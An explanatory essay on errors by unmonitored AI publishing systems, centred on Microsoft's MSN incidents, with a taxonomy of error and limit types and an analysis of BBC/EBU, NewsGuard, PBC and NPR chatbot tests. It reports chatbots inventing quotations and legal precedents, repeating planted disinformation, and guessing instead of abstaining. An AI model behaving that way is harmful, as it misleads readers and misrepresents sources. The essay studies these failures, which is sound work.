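# Are the errors of unmonitored AI systems temporary, or a limit of automated judgement?

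## The cases behind the debate and the two positions

Companies now use automated systems to choose, illustrate and write material for the public, often with few people checking the output. A system is *unmonitored* if its output appears or takes effect before anyone who could stop it has seen it. Such systems sometimes publish falsehoods, and sometimes material that is callous but not false. Some observers expect these errors to fade as the technology matures. Others think some of the errors occur because automated systems lack something they will never acquire. Several of the best-known cases come from MSN, Microsoft's news site.

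### Microsoft's news service, 2020 to 2023

In October 2023 The Guardian reported on the death of Lilie James, a 21-year-old sports coach, at a school in Sydney. Microsoft republished the story under licence on its own news service, where a poll generated by its software appeared beside the text. The poll asked, "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" and offered murder, accident or suicide as answers. In their CNN report *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff*, O'Sullivan and Gordon quote a reader who called it the "most pathetic, disgusting poll I've ever seen". According to Search Engine Land's *The Guardian accuses Microsoft of damaging its reputation with offensive AI-generated poll*, some readers demanded the dismissal of the journalist, who had no part in the poll.

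Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. She said the poll could distress James's family and had damaged the reputation of the newspaper and its reporters. She reminded him that The Guardian had already asked Microsoft not to use its experimental generative AI (software that produces new text or images) with Guardian journalism. She wanted the company to take full responsibility. Microsoft disabled polls on all news articles and said it was investigating the cause. It conceded that a poll "should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature".

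MSN had once depended on people for such decisions. According to O'Sullivan and Gordon, it employed more than 800 editors in 2018. In late May 2020, Microsoft told about 50 contractors that it would not need them after 30 June. According to the Chronicle, they used algorithms to spot trending stories among dozens of partner publications, rewrote headlines and found better photographs. One contractor said the work had already been "semi-automated for a few months". Several doubted that the software would do as well with fewer people monitoring it, and RNZ's *MSN replacing some journalists with robots* (2020) reported a warning that software unfamiliar with strict editorial guidelines might let inappropriate stories through.

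The software made its first embarrassing mistake within days. It illustrated an MSN story headlined "Little Mix star Jade Thirlwall says she faced horrific racism at school" with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of the British pop group, The Next Web (2020) reported. Thirlwall, who could not have known that software had chosen the photograph, complained that this happened to the two women "ALL THE TIME", which means people had been making the same mistake.

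The remaining staff could not stop the software from selecting stories, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*, a reprint of The Guardian's report. MSN told them to watch for The Guardian's article about the mistake and delete it if the software published it, and warned them that the software might then publish it again. They had already deleted other coverage of the mistake that the software had published. In July Microsoft also cut dozens of full-time MSN employees. Baker's *Microsoft jettisons dozens of full-time MSN jobs in favor of artificial intelligence* cites a former employee who said that the few people still overseeing the homepage were there mainly to prevent further gaffes.

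By 2023 the site was passing on falsehoods. In August it featured a story claiming that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence for the victims of the Maui wildfire. In September it republished an obituary of Brandon Hunter, a former basketball player, under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". In October it carried an invented report that Dean Preston, a San Francisco politician, had resigned after criticism from Elon Musk. Other publishers supplied the articles, and Microsoft's software gave them prominence. Some came from obscure websites that former MSN editors told CNN they would never have featured. Those editors are not neutral, since Microsoft had laid off some of them in favour of automation. But Microsoft described its feed as "tailored by an algorithm", and it refused to tell CNN how many human editors, if any, still worked on it.

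A travel article from August 2023 is harder to classify. "Headed to Ottawa? Here's what you shouldn't miss!" listed fifteen attractions and put the Ottawa Food Bank third. The entry read: "Life is already difficult enough. Consider going into it on an empty stomach." CTV News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa* identified a likely source for the wording on the food bank's website: "Life is challenging enough. Imagine facing it on an empty stomach." In the travel article, this appeal for sympathy became a tip for visitors. The pictures were also unreliable, and one used a Dallas arena to illustrate an Ottawa hockey game.

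Newspapers and readers attributed the article to AI, but Microsoft blamed "human error" in a statement to MobileSyrup (2023). It denied that "an unsupervised AI" had published the article and said that the content came from "algorithmic techniques with human review", not from a large language model or AI system. According to CBS News' *Microsoft pulls computer-generated article that recommended tourists visit the Ottawa Food Bank*, the food bank's communications manager, Samantha Koziara, thought the line had plainly not passed a human editor. A journalist at Insider also doubted the human review because Microsoft Travel had published other articles with nonsensical passages, HKCERT (2023) notes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, maintains a catalogue of AI incidents. The summary in its entry *Microsoft AI Recommends Food Bank as Tourist Attraction, Sparks Outrage* (2023) states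 that the article appeared "without human review", though the summary is itself labelled "AI generated".

Koziara and the Insider journalist were reasoning from how the articles read, and Microsoft did not say in its statement who had reviewed the food bank article or how. If Microsoft's account is right, a person let a bad output through, and the article is evidence against human review at least as much as against automation.

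### Degrees of monitoring

Strictly, "human review" means that a person examines an output before it takes effect and can change or stop it. Companies use similar phrases for much looser arrangements, in which people may never read most of what an algorithm selects. For example, Microsoft Start, the companion service to MSN, claimed "human oversight" for the algorithms that comb through hundreds of thousands of pieces of partners' content, according to Engadget's *Microsoft retracts AI-written article advising tourists to visit a food bank*.

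Monitoring ranges from no checking to a check on every item. With no checking, nobody looks at the output before or after it appears. It is slightly better for a company to act on complaints, so that readers do the checking and staff remove what readers object to. MSN was close to this in June 2020, when employees could delete a story but could not stop it from being published. Under sampling, reviewers read a fraction of the output before release, and the rest goes unmonitored. Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each item.

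Even when people check AI output, they may not check it thoroughly. Rob Nicholls, in an essay on the James poll for The Conversation, mentions a News Corp team of four who used AI to produce about 3,000 articles a week and made sure that the content made sense. If each person did nothing but read their 750 articles for forty hours a week, each article would get a little over three minutes. Readers can seldom tell how a page was produced. The Ottawa article's byline was "Microsoft Travel", which didn't show whether a person or a program had written it.

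### Language models and hallucination

Most of the argument since 2022 has been about *language models*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the word or word fragment that came next in each passage. To answer a question, the model calculates probabilities for what might come next. The program picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

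This makes a language model quite unlike a database. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said at Davos that a database query returns pretty much the information somebody put in, whereas a language model asked the same question several times gives slightly different answers (World Economic Forum, 2024). The basic procedure also has no step that checks whether the finished sentence is true. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT writes what makes sense in a pattern, whether or not it is true.

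A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement generated by an AI model. In the standard example, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief in a personal injury case, and the draft cited at least six precedents that did not exist. A federal judge fined his firm $5,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. An invented case has a name, a court and a date, as a real one does, so a model that has learned the pattern of citations can produce either.

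The word "hallucination" is contentious. Suleyman said at Davos that he thought of the variation more as creativity and counted it among the models' strengths. On the other side of the debate, the interviewee in getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is* rejects the word because it implies a subjective experience of perceiving something.

After training a model to predict the next word, developers have people rate or correct its answers and train it further on those judgements. They also connect models to outside documents, a technique called retrieval, so that an answer can draw on a current news report instead of relying on the training text. One point in dispute is how much these measures reduce errors.

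The term "hallucination" also does not describe several of MSN's errors. The Little Mix software attached a real photograph to the wrong person, the feed repeated other publishers' fabrications, and the James poll contained no claim.

### The transitional view

The *transitional view* is that further development will reduce the errors of deployed AI tools to a level people accept from other people. Suleyman represents this view. In *Agents of action*, a set of predictions for 2025, he called hallucinations a "critical blocker" to the adoption of AI and forecast "enormous progress" against them. He did not promise to eliminate them, but he thought that within a year people would not be "fussing about them as much" and that an AI would be at least as reliable as a search engine on most topics.

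He based his view on specific deficiencies. A system confined to a chat window, he argued, knows little about what its user is doing or wants, so developers should let it see what the user sees. Models were still improving quickly, as was the retrieval that supplies them with documents. He expected progress to come from many small gains rather than a single breakthrough.

He gave a longer timetable for systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reports his estimate that these systems would need two more generations of models and up to 100 times more computing power to perform consistently. In December 2025, Bloomberg (2025) asked him about AI that books tickets or buys gifts. He said it could be "magical" when it worked but "doesn't always get it right", and that Microsoft had not yet made it generally available.

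The argument relies heavily on comparing AI with people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways", as Business Today (2025) reported. He cited internal tests in which his company's models had outperformed people on structured factual quizzes. This is a developer's account of its own product, based on questions with checkable answers. Still, human performance is a reasonable standard, since a human editor could also have confused the two singers in Thirlwall's complaint.

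### The limit view

On the *limit view*, some of these errors occur because automated systems lack something that further development will not provide. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, put this view bluntly in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). "This isn't fixable," she said, calling the problem "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases".

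Such a claim starts from the fact that training rewards a model for producing likely text. Scientific American reports that many machine-learning experts doubt hallucination can be fixed, because a model that writes a false but fluent sentence is doing what its developers trained it to do. Better training would then make the text more convincing, but that text would be true only to the extent that likely text is also true. The interviewee in getAbstract, who holds this view, accepts that human feedback could train out certain kinds of error, but notes reports that Google's contract workers had instructions to check whether answers looked plausible, not whether they were correct.

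Nicholls bases his version of the argument on common sense rather than truth. He argued in The Conversation that minimising the harm from actual use of a model requires common sense, "a trait that can't be programmed into large language models". His example is a poll that appeared beside a report of a young woman's death. Readers would not have minded a poll about the result of next weekend's match, but this one was offensive, and a more accurate model might not have prevented it.

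Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, extends the claim to editing as a whole. In the University of Sydney's *Replacing news editors with AI is a worry for misinformation*, he writes that handing editorial responsibilities to AI carries serious risks "whether now or in the future", partly "because of the nature of AI". He says such systems invent facts, carry biases from their training data and, unlike human editors, cannot meaningfully explain their decisions. But his evidence comes from ChatGPT in mid-2023, so to support his claim about the future he would need to show that these faults belong to the technology and not just to that product.

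The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Suleyman expects some hallucinations to remain, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press that there would always be "some rate" at which a model predicts the next word inaccurately. Bender could still be right if the *error rate*, the share of outputs that fail a stated standard, fell a long way, and Suleyman could be right even if it never reached zero. They disagree about whether the remaining errors will be the sort that people already tolerate from one another.

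### Blaming the deployment

Others blame the institutions that use the tools. Techdirt's *Microsoft's Use Of 'AI' In Journalism Has Been An Irresponsible Mess* accuses media companies of adopting AI "with zero interest in whether it actually works" and finds Microsoft little better, adding that MSN had already been drifting towards clickbait for years. Nicholls partly shares this view. Besides his point about common sense, he observes that polls keep readers engaged, that AI makes them cheap, and that Microsoft had no "human in the loop", or very little human involvement.

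The record at MSN gives this answer some support. The Guardian had told Microsoft that it objected to generative AI before the poll appeared. Microsoft had built or bought a system that its own staff could not hold back, and had then dismissed many of the people who used to choose the stories. In 2023 it responded by turning the polls off, which required no advance in AI. Someone at Microsoft could have kept polls off stories about deaths from the start, whatever the software could understand.

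## Kinds of error and kinds of limit

Microsoft called the James poll "inappropriate content", according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, but did not call it inaccurate. Inappropriateness and inaccuracy are different faults and may need different remedies.

### Error against a standard

An *error* is an output that fails a stated standard, but people often leave the standard out. The computer scientist Usama Fayyad, quoted in Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, thinks saying that a model "made an error" is more precise than saying it hallucinated. But the phrase is precise only if someone has said what a correct output would have been.

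The same outputs can have two error rates, depending on what counts as an error. In *Loss*, a history of the concept, Campolo (2025) quotes a paper on a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The program's error rate was 37.5% if its first guess had to be right, and 17.0% if the right answer only had to be among its first five guesses.

Campolo compares two ideas of error. Astronomers who measured a star's position several times got different results, and they thought of error as the distance between a measurement and the unknown true position. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early *neural network* (a program made of simple connected units) in 1958, later defined error as the difference between the network's response and the one its trainer desired. Machine learning still uses Rosenblatt's idea. A *loss function* measures how far each output is from the desired one, and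 training adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Unlike a star's position, a desired response is something a person has to choose. Early in a language model's training, the desired response is just the next word of a text, whether or not the text is true.

Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, argues that anyone who says an algorithm failed is revealing how they think it should work. Others may look at the same event and see "a system working as intended". Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops?*, add that this judgement depends on which thresholds matter and who has the power to diagnose a failure. That doesn't make error a matter of opinion, because once people have agreed on a standard, they can usually establish whether an output meets it.

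### Five kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a *false statement*. The invented report of Dean Preston's resignation was one, and Ananny and Hudson mention Apple news alerts about events that never happened. People detect a false statement by comparing it with the facts.

An output has a *wrong or missing source* if it supports a claim with a source that is invented or unsuitable, or gives no source at all. Shao (2025) reports in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The bad source also led to a false statement in that case, but a true statement with an invented citation would still have this kind of error.

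In a *bad inference*, the information is correct but the conclusion is wrong. Ananny reports that software at the airline TUI classified passengers with the title "Miss" as children. The titles were accurate, but the software counted each grown woman who used that title at about 77 pounds instead of 152, so the calculated load was too low.

A *true but inappropriate output* contains nothing false but does not suit its readers, its subject or the material around it. The category also includes unsuitable questions and pictures, which are neither true nor false. The travel article's advice to visit a food bank "on an empty stomach" is an example of a true but inappropriate output.

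The last kind is the *correct pursuit of a badly chosen goal* set by the software's owners. Ananny and Hudson introduce an article by Eugene Jang about healthcare companies that knowingly used faulty decision-making software for financial gain. If a company's goal is to spend less on claims, a wrongful refusal of care meets that goal, even though it is an error from the patient's point of view.

One failure can belong to several kinds, and people tend to choose a remedy for the kind they notice. Ananny served on a University of Southern California task force that examined exam-proctoring software, which watched students through their webcams for signs of cheating. The software made bad inferences, with a higher error rate when detecting the faces of dark-skinned students. The task force also questioned the assumption that students had a quiet room at home, and Ananny traces the problem further,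 to a business model of large classes and cheap, standardised exams. The university dropped the software because it was unreliable. Ananny finds that reason too narrow, since a vendor could remove the objection by repairing the face detection and leave the surveillance in place. TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* similarly argues that people rush to fix an algorithm and rarely ask whether it should be making the decision.

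### Where the poll belongs

The James poll was an inappropriate output, although it contained no false statements. It was also correctly labelled "Insights by AI", as shown in a screenshot described in a report from The Verge, reposted by AIPressRoom. Its list of answers arguably misled readers by implying that each was a real possibility, but Anna Bateson's complaint about distress and reputational damage did not depend on that.

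The poll may also have been a correct way to pursue a badly chosen goal. In *Early Results Are In*, Disqus, which sells commenting software to publishers, promotes its polls as part of an "engagement loop" that lengthens visits and creates more opportunities to make money. This is a vendor's account of a different product, so it is only indirect evidence of what Microsoft wanted. But if Microsoft wanted engagement, a poll that provoked readers into responding may have achieved it, and a more capable model with the same goal might have written an even more provocative question.

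A 2024 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute lists the poll among journalism's failures with generative AI, along with a fabricated interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher and a sports report that called a school team "WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT". According to the essay, these mistakes involve factual accuracy, editorial judgement, taste and system design. Fewer fabricated interviews would not be evidence that automated polls had become more tasteful.

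### Four senses of "limit"

Those who say that AI will never do something may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

A *mathematical* limit exists if no system of a specified type can do the task, however much its developers enlarge or train it. The evidence is a proof, so any dispute is about whether the proof applies to the system in question. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that theorems hold only under their stated assumptions and that a bound can be valid but numerically loose. A proof that a language model must get at least one answer in a billion wrong, for example, would establish a real limit, but one too small to matter to an editor.

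An *informational* limit exists if the facts needed for a correct answer are not in the data. TUI's software identified children by a title that girls and grown women share. Neither a program nor a person could have got every case right from the title alone. TUI later switched to passengers' ages. One can test for this kind of limit by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the errors stop, or by giving a competent person the same data and seeing whether they do better. Sometimes nobody can supply the fact, for example because it concerns a future event.

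An *architectural* limit is a limit of one design that another design might not have. Rosenblatt's approach met strong criticism in the 1960s and 1970s. Campolo recounts that by 1986 researchers had shown how to train networks with hidden units between input and output, which could handle a much wider range of problems. The early networks' inability to solve those problems therefore did not show that no neural network could.

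Zhao also covers a mathematical example of how much a network's design can matter. The example starts with a function whose graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, like a tent. Applying the function twenty times in a row gives a zigzag with 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, straight pieces. A network with twenty layers can reproduce the zigzag with two simple units per layer, forty in all. A network with only one layer of such units could also reproduce it, but would need more than a million of them, because each unit adds at most one piece. The way to test for an architectural limit is to build a network with a different architecture and compare the two on the same task.

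A *normative* limit exists if no machine output would count as the decision people wanted. For example, someone who wants an editor to apologise will not be satisfied by a program that generates the same words. Accuracy measurements are irrelevant to such a claim, which usually depends on who must answer for the decision. One can test for such a limit by imagining that the output is exactly what a good editor would have produced. If people would then no longer object, their objection was about quality and the limit was not normative.

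Rob Nicholls's claim that common sense "can't be programmed into large language models" is architectural as he words it, because it doesn't rule out common sense in another kind of system. Emily Bender's remark about a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses is also about a particular technology. Uri Gal's appeal to "the nature of AI" is broader. His point that AI cannot meaningfully explain its decisions could be architectural or normative. A better design might help if he means that current systems give unreliable accounts of how they reached an answer, but it would not if he means that an explanation must come from someone who is accountable.

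Ananny and Hudson suggest that some errors may be impossible to correct. Their reasons include the flawed thinking behind a system, the complexity of the environments it encounters and too little investment in maintenance. The last is not a limit in any of the four senses, because more money would fix it.

### Making the two views testable

The transitional view is testable if it includes a fixed set of tasks, a predicted error rate and a date for reaching it. Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations had a date but no error rate. His comparison with a search engine was closer to a test, but someone would still have to choose the topics and measure how often search engines mislead people.

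The proctoring vendor's assurances were weaker. It told Ananny's university that more data and better models would eventually make the software treat all skin colours equally, and promised an update. But it would not allow independent verification, and it was unclear whether the university would learn the new error rate. A testable promise would have been, for example, that by 1 September the software would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of students in each group on a specified set of 10,000 recordings. Ananny also notes that companies sometimes present errors as a necessary step towards a better system. They can keep making that claim indefinitely if they set no deadline.

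The acceptable level of error need not be zero. Campolo writes that in lectures that began in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered how a network of unreliable parts could still work with acceptable accuracy. He proposed carrying each message on many lines at once, so that the network could work even when some parts failed. The transitional view also allows some errors, but it bases the acceptable level on how well people perform, so someone has to measure people on the same tasks.

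Developers expect a model's error rate to fall as the model goes through its training examples repeatedly, but it may still do badly on new ones. Ananny cites a review of more than 600 machine-learning tools for diagnosing Covid-19 patients or predicting how ill they would become. None was clinically useful, partly because of mistakes in training and testing.

Claims about limits can be just as hard to test. Campolo (2026), in *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, observes that people use error rates to draw and redraw the border between human and machine capabilities. If a critic says that machines cannot do a task, then picks a new task whenever a machine succeeds, no result can count against the critic's claim. The critic can fairly reply that the machine passed the test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure, but should say beforehand which result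 would be convincing.

### Rates, counts and averages

The number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of outputs, so it can rise even as the rate falls. Suppose a publisher's software produces 1,000 items a month and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. A few years later the rate has fallen to 0.5%, but the software produces 50,000 items a month, so there are 250 errors. To get back to 50, the publisher would need a rate of 0.1%.

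The software's developer could truthfully say that it had become much more reliable, and the person who handles complaints that things had got worse. A reader deciding whether to trust one article needs the error rate, but the number of errors matters more to the people they harm and the staff who correct them. Catalogues of AI failures, such as the one with over 1,700 entries that Ananny mentions, supply counts, which nobody can turn into a rate without knowing how many outputs were correct.

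Observed error rates can also stay flat while a system improves, because people give a better system harder work. Suppose a model gets 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones wrong. If 10% of its tasks are hard, its overall error rate is 3.8%. Its successor halves both rates, to 1% and 10%, but users respond by making 30% of its tasks hard. The overall rate is then 3.7%, almost the same as before.

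Conversely, errors can stop without any improvement in the system. After an internal audit found that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm treated white people as more salient than Black people, the company dropped the algorithm and let users choose the crop, according to Ananny. A test of the transitional view therefore needs fixed tasks.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If software wrongly flags 1% of 900 light-skinned students and 10% of 100 dark-skinned students, the overall rate is 1.9%, which is close to the rate for light-skinned students and far below the rate for dark-skinned students. An average can also hide rare but grave failures. If software attached 10,000 polls to news stories and all were harmless except the James poll, the error rate would be 0.01%, but few people would judge the service by that figure.

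Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a failure occurs independently in one output in 10,000, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some errors also cause later harm that a count of errors would not include. Ananny and Hudson note that when Los Angeles sent false evacuation alerts during the January 2025 fires, officials feared that residents would ignore later, accurate ones.

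The table gives each view's predictions, assuming that those who hold the transitional view have named their tasks, level and date.

| Kind of error | Transitional view | Limit view |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The rate on fixed questions falls to that of competent people by the stated date. | The rate may fall but levels off above that point, because likely text is not always true or because the facts are missing. |
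| Wrong or missing source | Invented and unsuitable citations become as rare as in competent people's work. | Invented citations may become rarer, but systems continue to treat satire or rumour as evidence. |
| Bad inference | Better models and fuller data bring the rate down to the human level. | Errors persist where the data lack the deciding fact or the design cannot handle the case. |
| True but inappropriate output | Readers who do not know the source object to machine choices no more often than to editors' choices. | Readers object more often to machine choices, especially in unusual cases. If the limit is normative, some object even to identical choices once they know the source. |
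| Correct pursuit of a badly chosen goal | Greater accuracy alone does not help. Errors fall if owners set better goals or later systems can recognise bad ones. | Errors persist and may grow as systems pursue the goal more effectively, because choosing a goal takes judgement that the systems lack. |

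## Whether error rates are falling

### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC has twice tested four AI assistants on questions about the news: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. It collected the first set of answers in December 2024. It collected the second set in May and June 2025 as part of a larger project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists checked each answer for problems with accuracy, sourcing and context, for opinion presented as fact, and for opinions the assistant had added. They then rated how serious each problem was.

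According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 51% of 362 answers in the first round had at least one significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 in the second. Confusion of fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%, and lack of context from 22% to 13%. Accuracy improved less, with the share of answers that had significant accuracy problems falling from 31% to 25%. This was mostly because Gemini's share fell from 46% to 25%. Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

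These samples are small. If they were independent random samples, the 95% margin of error on the 14-point fall in significant issues would be about eight points, so some real improvement is likely. The margin on the six-point fall in accuracy problems would be about seven points, so chance alone could explain it.

The BBC also tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, but the free versions that most people use in the second. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the progress. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence of how a newer model would have performed. Several questions in the second round concerned events of 2025, such as Donald Trump's tariffs, so the two rounds did not use the fixed set of tasks that a proper test of the transitional view needs.

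The raters also had a stake in the results. Broadcasters worry that assistants will take their audiences, and BBC journalists were judging how competitors had used the BBC's own work. But they were well placed to notice when an assistant had distorted a BBC report. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested after the first round that the BBC should add independent reviewers and measure how often people make similar mistakes. The second suggestion matters more here, because without a human score on the same questions, nobody can tell how close 37% is to the level the transitional view predicts.

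### The same test in 18 countries

For the larger project, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the four assistants 30 shared questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, or 81% if minor issues are included. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%.

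The 45% and the BBC's earlier 37% come from different sets of answers and different raters, so the higher figure does not mean that the assistants got worse. Gemini also accounts for much of the 45%. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Gemini's problems were mainly with sources. The test was demanding on that point because each question began with a request, which few ordinary users make, to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

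The choice of questions also had a large effect. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A tester could therefore get a high or a low error rate from the same four products by choosing different questions. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and questions that mix fact with opinion.

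Out-of-date information was among the most common faults. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article to support a claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Web search can give a model facts from after its training, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as Copilot did when it gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer that named him as the current pope.

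Of 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and supplied two more that the BBC could not find anywhere. This is the same fault as the invented precedents in the New York lawyer's brief, and it persisted in a product that had access to the relevant articles. The journalists also recorded lapses of tone, which no measure of accuracy would detect.

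### NewsGuard and the end of refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has found a much less encouraging trend. It audits the leading chatbots with ten false claims circulating in the news. It presents each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. The chatbot may repeat the claim, debunk it, or give no answer.

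According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share of non-answers fell from 31% to zero. The table also includes the audits of June 2025, from NewsGuard (2025), and July 2025, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two Augusts, the last column is 100% minus the other two.

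| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots gave more false answers in August 2025 than a year earlier, and also more correct ones. Whether they had improved depends on how one counts refusals. In July 2025, NewsGuard's "fail rate" included both false answers and non-answers. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year. But in September, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average fail rate had doubled, which is true only if refusals don't count as failures.

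A system can get better at every question and still give more false answers if it stops *abstaining*, that is, declining to answer when it is not confident enough. Suppose a chatbot faces 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The old version answers only the easy ones and gets 2 wrong. The new version gets 1 of the easy ones wrong, but it also attempts the hard ones and gets 15 wrong. False answers rise from 2 to 16, although correct answers also rise, from 48 to 84.

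The EBU's researchers saw the same change in behaviour. The assistants refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round, but only 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, in the larger project. Models tend to guess partly because training and testing reward it, and a company may lose users to competitors if its chatbot often says "I don't know".

Whether this trade is good depends on the use. Someone researching a rumour may prefer a chatbot that always answers and is right 65% of the time to one that is right half the time and usually gives no answer otherwise, at least if they check its sources. When an unmonitored system publishes to a large audience, leaving out an item does little harm compared with what a false one may do. MSN's readers would have lost nothing if its software had not attached a poll to the report of Lilie James's death.

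The drop in refusals may not explain the whole increase. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%, though the newly answered questions may have been harder. NewsGuard attributes much of the increase to web search, which the chatbots had since gained. Search gave them access to current reporting, but also to obscure websites and social media posts, some of them planted by Russian disinformation networks, and the chatbots often failed to tell these from reliable outlets. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web search and the greater willingness to answer also made chatbots more accurate on some prompts. NewsGuard's totals don't separate the effects of the two changes.

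Another, simpler reason for caution about the doubling is that NewsGuard chooses new claims for every audit. The rate of false answers jumped from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August, and the technology is unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a month. A comparison of July 2025 with August 2024 would have shown almost no increase. Results for single products are even less stable, because each chatbot gives only 30 responses per audit. Perplexity repeated false claims in none of its responses in August 2024 and in 46% a year later (Euronews, 2025), while the rate for the French company Mistral stayed at 37%. Anthropic's Claude had the lowest rate in August 2025, at 10%, or three responses out of 30.

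In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28% for 11 chatbots, lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The audits give no good evidence that chatbots became less prone to repeat false claims between mid-2025 and early 2026, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest improvement. They are also stress tests that use claims selected because they are false and some prompts written to mislead, so the result does not mean that 28% of everyday answers are false.

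### Tests in 2026

In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), a Polish company that studies newspaper readership, presented a replication of the EBU's study. PBC put 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) gives results that look almost identical to the EBU's. In PBC's test, 46% of answers had at least one significant error (45% in the EBU's), 27% had serious sourcing problems (31%) and 19% had serious accuracy problems (20%).

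The two studies' results are less alike than they first appear, partly because PBC left out Copilot and included material from lifestyle and specialist magazines as well as newspapers. For national dailies, the category most like the EBU's news questions, 33% of answers had a significant error, compared with 67% for upmarket women's magazines and 60% for specialist titles on subjects such as health and gardening. The sourcing figure seems to be an average for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, because the table lists Gemini as having given no sources. The EBU counted an answer without sources as a significant problem, so the Polish figure would have been higher under its rules. PBC's results show that the faults were not limited to public broadcasters' questions or their journalists' ratings, but not whether the error rate had changed since the previous summer.

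A more useful test followed in August 2026, described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot that NPR asked rejected the premise.

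NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than the search engines, even though NPR's standard for search engines was lenient. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine as failing if all the relevant links on its first page of results were false. A page with one accurate link among several false ones would therefore have passed, though readers might not have clicked on the accurate one.

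This bears on Mustafa Suleyman's forecast that AI would soon be at least as reliable as a search engine on most topics. The chatbots met that standard on one difficult topic, in English, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did not. The summaries debunked most of the false stories but failed more often than ordinary links did, and those in Bing, the search engine of Suleyman's company, usually failed to debunk them. The summaries are more relevant to unmonitored publication than the chatbots, because people see them without asking for an AI's answer.

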